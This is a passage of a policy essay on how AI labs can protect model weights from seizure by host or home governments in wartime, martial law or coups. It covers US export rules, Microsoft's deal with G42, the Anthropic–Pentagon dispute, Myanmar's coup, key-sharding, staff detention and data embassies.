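These laws give a government powers but are weak evidence that it will use them. Israel's state of emergency has lasted through quiet years as well as wars, and no public report describes any of the three governments seizing a lab's weights.

South Korea's martial law of December 2024 better shows how quickly a government can start using such powers. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it late in the evening, with no war under way. Soldiers entered the National Election Commission and photographed its servers, and the first decree ordered striking trainee doctors back to work within 48 hours. The National Assembly voted to end martial law within about three hours. This constitutional safeguard worked, but only after soldiers had entered the server room. A lab in Seoul should therefore decide in advance what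 a night guard does when soldiers arrive, because the guard will have to respond before the lab's lawyers get there.

### The terms the United States sets in the Gulf

The United States controls the sale of most advanced AI chips, so it can set conditions for data centres abroad. It also briefly had a rule on the export of model weights. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* dates the rule to 13 January 2025, with compliance due on 15 May. The rule created an export category for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Training the hypothetical model with one trillion weights on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new category would not have required a licence to export it.

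The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and notes that it was never enforced. The change also removed the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This makes it easier for a US lab to keep an encrypted backup abroad, although sanctions and other export rules may still apply. A later administration could restore the control, perhaps at a time when a lab wanted to move its weights.

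The November rule tightens controls on chips by restoring licence requirements for several groups of countries, including group D:4. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS based on a visit in late 2024, placed the UAE in that group, and an Emirati official complained of being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the US that meet reporting requirements.

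US export restrictions still apply after the chips leave the United States. A lab based outside the United States would need a licence to move its chips from Abu Dhabi to Singapore during a war. Yandex moved its three supercomputers within about two weeks of the last strike on its data centres, and a licence application could easily take longer. A lab in the Gulf should ask about a fallback destination for its chips when it applies to import them.

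A data centre also needs a licence if it provides substantial computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Another tenant could therefore disrupt the supply of a lab that rents space in a Gulf data centre, so the lab should ask the owner who the other tenants are.

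Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024. An Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement covers security and compliance with US and international rules. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which developed it in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments, according to Microsoft (2024).

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke openly about the risk to model weights and estimated that promising ways to encrypt them while they are in use were at least a year away, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate, restricted-access part of the data centre for the chips and weights.

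CSIS reports that the deal forbids G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and requires Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or armies. Contractors for the US Defense Department test the data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit. G42 said it had adopted more than 100 controls from a US government security standard, and that compliance costs were driving customers to competitors. The researchers toured one data centre and found no reason to doubt that its security matched normal US commercial practice, but they questioned whether commercial security in either the UAE or the United States would be enough against an attack by a state.

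In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had a licence to send tens of thousands more Nvidia chips to the UAE and planned to spend $7.9 billion there, according to Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE*. To get the licence, Microsoft had to meet cyber and physical security requirements (Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025)).

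These terms mainly address the fear that US technology will reach China. None of the measures CSIS lists deals with a wartime order from the Emirati government. The government could have its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, carry out such an order, since he also chairs G42. G42 and its subsidiary Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft, with a planned capacity of 160 megawatts, to run AI models.

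There is no public evidence that the UAE has tried to take weights from these sites, and it has a strong reason not to, because Washington could stop approving chip exports to it. That risk probably deters the UAE more than the contract does. It would be a weaker deterrent if the government doubted it would survive the war, since next year's chips would then matter much less.

### The dispute between the US government and Anthropic

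A company can find it harder to escape pressure from its home government than from a host government, because its managers, bank accounts and best customers are in its home country. The clearest recent example of pressure from a home government comes from the United States.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain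 risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth moved to carry out his threat. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

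The government's main argument is that an army can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support. Hegseth said he had other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. Government lawyers also said Anthropic could not be trusted and might manipulate its models to undermine military systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), writing for a pro-Trump policy institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier that controls lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

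Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to particular military operations. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which partly addresses the concern about dependence, although changing suppliers during a war would still be disruptive.

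The government used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a proper hearing. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. She also found it contradictory that the government had threatened to declare the company essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger.

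On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that over-restricted models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

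War affected how quickly Anthropic could get help from a court. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures within a month while the case continued. The Washington court refused to do the same on 8 April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during "an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The ceasefire with Iran had started the day before the ruling, so judges may remain cautious even after fighting pauses.

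In this dispute the government wanted to change the terms of use and did not ask for a copy of the weights. Its agencies were already using Claude through Anthropic's partners, on systems that Anthropic couldn't monitor. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were purely contractual, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Any lab that installs a model inside a government's systems will have much the same problem, because it may never learn of a breach that it could sue over.

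The case also creates a problem for automatic deletion. A key that expires unless someone abroad renews it protects weights in a captured building, but a general would see it as a way for foreigners to shut off the army's model, which is very close to what Katsas feared. A lab that sells to an army should keep such devices off the army's copy, or agree in writing on exactly when they operate. Otherwise, they could become evidence that the lab is a saboteur.

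The US government could still invoke the Defense Production Act against an AI lab. It has long used the Act to move its orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue. Whether it could also use the Act to force a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards is untested.

### When soldiers take over

When Myanmar's army took power on 1 February 2021, soldiers entered data centres in Yangon and other cities before dawn and ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet. They also cut wires without knowing what they did, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald.

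According to the Internet Society's *National shutdown*, the connection failed at different times and to different degrees across internet providers, which suggests that the country had no central switch. That would explain why the army had to send soldiers to the data centres. Soldiers who want model weights will need technicians even more than the soldiers in Yangon did, because copying a model, unlike cutting a cable, requires somebody who knows which machines hold it and how to get past the controls.

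The legal paperwork came the following week, when Myanmar's new regime circulated a 36-page cybersecurity bill that would give it wide access to users' data, and told foreign telecoms companies that they couldn't reject it. The regime also put signals officers in charge of the telecommunications department. The two foreign-owned operators, Telenor and Ooredoo, followed many of its orders, including nightly shutdowns. A lab that had studied only the country's statutes in January 2021 would have learned very little about what it would face in February.

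By the summer of 2021, Myanmar's military regime had ordered telecoms executives, including foreigners, not to leave the country without permission, Reuters reported. It was also pressing their companies to switch on equipment for intercepting calls and messages. Telenor decided to sell its Myanmar business and completed the sale in 2022. Campaigners objected that the buyer would get the records of millions of customers. An AI lab that sold a local subsidiary in a hurry could hand over model weights in the same way, so it should remove or cryptographically erase them before it starts negotiating.

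A foreign army is bound by rules that don't apply to a coup. Under the 1907 Hague Regulations, an occupier may not confiscate private property. It may seize privately owned equipment for transmitting news, but must return it and pay compensation when peace comes. Lawyers could argue over whether an AI server counts as such equipment, and returning the server would not recover any copies made of the model weights. The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits "physical or moral coercion" of protected civilians to obtain information. An occupier that tortures an engineer for a password commits a war crime, but a possible trial years later offers the engineer little protection at the time.

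### Leaving local staff nothing to hand over

A lab can make it impossible for its staff in an exposed country to comply with a demand for the weights. It keeps no unencrypted weights there and spreads the shares of each key across countries so that no single country contains enough to rebuild it. Local researchers send their experiments to machines abroad and receive only the results. If an official orders the office manager to hand over the model, the manager can truthfully say that nobody in the building can do it.

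The lab has to set up this arrangement before anyone makes a demand, because courts tend to be more sympathetic to people who never had the means to comply than to people who gave up the means after receiving an order. The lab also has to make the arrangement easy to prove, for example with an outside auditor's report that the manager can show to a judge or military officer.

This works for a research office but not for a data centre that serves users, because the weights have to be unencrypted in the chips' memory while the model runs. Microsoft's planned sites in the UAE are meant to serve users. A lab that wants to protect its best model from a host government therefore has to serve the country from abroad, or install only an older or smaller model that it could accept losing.

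It also offers little protection against the lab's own government. A US court can generally order a US company to produce material it controls abroad, and headquarters can instruct custodians in Tallinn and Tokyo to send their shares. A lab could give some shares to an independent foreign trustee who doesn't take orders from headquarters. But its government might regard that as defiance, and the lab would have to trust the trustee not to lose or sell the share.

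A government that can't get the weights from local staff can detain them until headquarters complies. In March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, had not produced messages for a drug investigation. WhatsApp said it could not provide information it didn't have. Its inability to comply did not prevent the arrest, though another judge ordered Dzodan's release the next day.

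According to the Washington Post, Russian agents went to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow in September 2021 and told her to get an opposition voting app removed within 24 hours or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the agents found her there. Within hours, the app was gone from both Google's and Apple's stores.

A judge in Brazil was willing to intervene overnight, but Google had no reason to expect that in Russia. Google could also reverse its concession by restoring the app once its employee was safe. A lab can't take back weights it has handed over, so it has reason to refuse for longer, and its employee may be jailed for longer as a result. If local engineers are exempt from military service, the state can also pressure them by threatening to revoke the exemption.

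No technical design can stop a government from detaining a lab's staff to put pressure on the lab. A lab can reduce the danger by keeping anyone with authority over the weights out of the country, including on business trips, and by moving willing staff abroad before it refuses an important demand. It can also decide in peacetime what it would give up for a prisoner's release, such as money, an office full of equipment or a regional service. I think a lab that hasn't decided this shouldn't open an office in a country where its staff are likely to be detained.

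A state may prohibit security designs that block its access to data. A 2016 Russian law requires messaging services to give the security service the means to decrypt users' messages, and Russia tried to block Telegram in 2018 for refusing. Democracies have also pushed for such access. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from users in the United Kingdom after the government reportedly ordered it to provide a way to read encrypted data.

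Export rules can also restrict where a lab sends its weights. South Korea requires approval before a company exports certain "national core technologies" that it developed with state research funding. If the government added a lab's training methods to its list of these technologies, the lab could need a permit to send its weights to its own backup site abroad.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country agrees to treat the data as if it were on foreign soil. Estonia made the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017 to keep copies of its essential state records there. Luxembourg promised not to enter the premises without Estonia's permission and not to search or requisition what is inside. Because the servers are in a Luxembourg government data centre rather than an actual embassy, their protection comes mainly from this agreement.

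Gulf states want to attract business by letting foreign law apply to data held on their territory. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies foreign law to data that foreign customers keep in designated data centres there. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 for several kinds of "AI hub", including some that private companies could run under the law of another state.

Under such an agreement, a host government that seized a lab's weights could be breaking a promise to another country, not just exercising its ordinary domestic powers. But the lab would depend on its home government to make the agreement and defend it. The agreement would not protect the lab from its home government, and might leave it more exposed to that government if it extended the home state's laws to a site they had not previously covered.

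Even real embassies are sometimes left unprotected in wars and revolutions. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires the host to protect a mission's premises, property and archives "even in case of armed conflict". Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 and, with their government's approval, held its staff for 444 days. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it ordered foreign embassies there to close, and its soldiers entered several diplomatic buildings. The Kuwaiti government that had accepted those missions was in exile. A data embassy agreement could fail in the same way, because the state that signed it may lose control of the building to an invader that did not.

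The agreement also provides no physical protection against missiles. Estonia's copies are safer mainly because they are in Luxembourg, about 1,600 kilometres from Tallinn and surrounded by countries at peace. Bahrain's law had been in force for more than seven years when Iranian strikes destroyed the data that Amazon's customers had stored only there.
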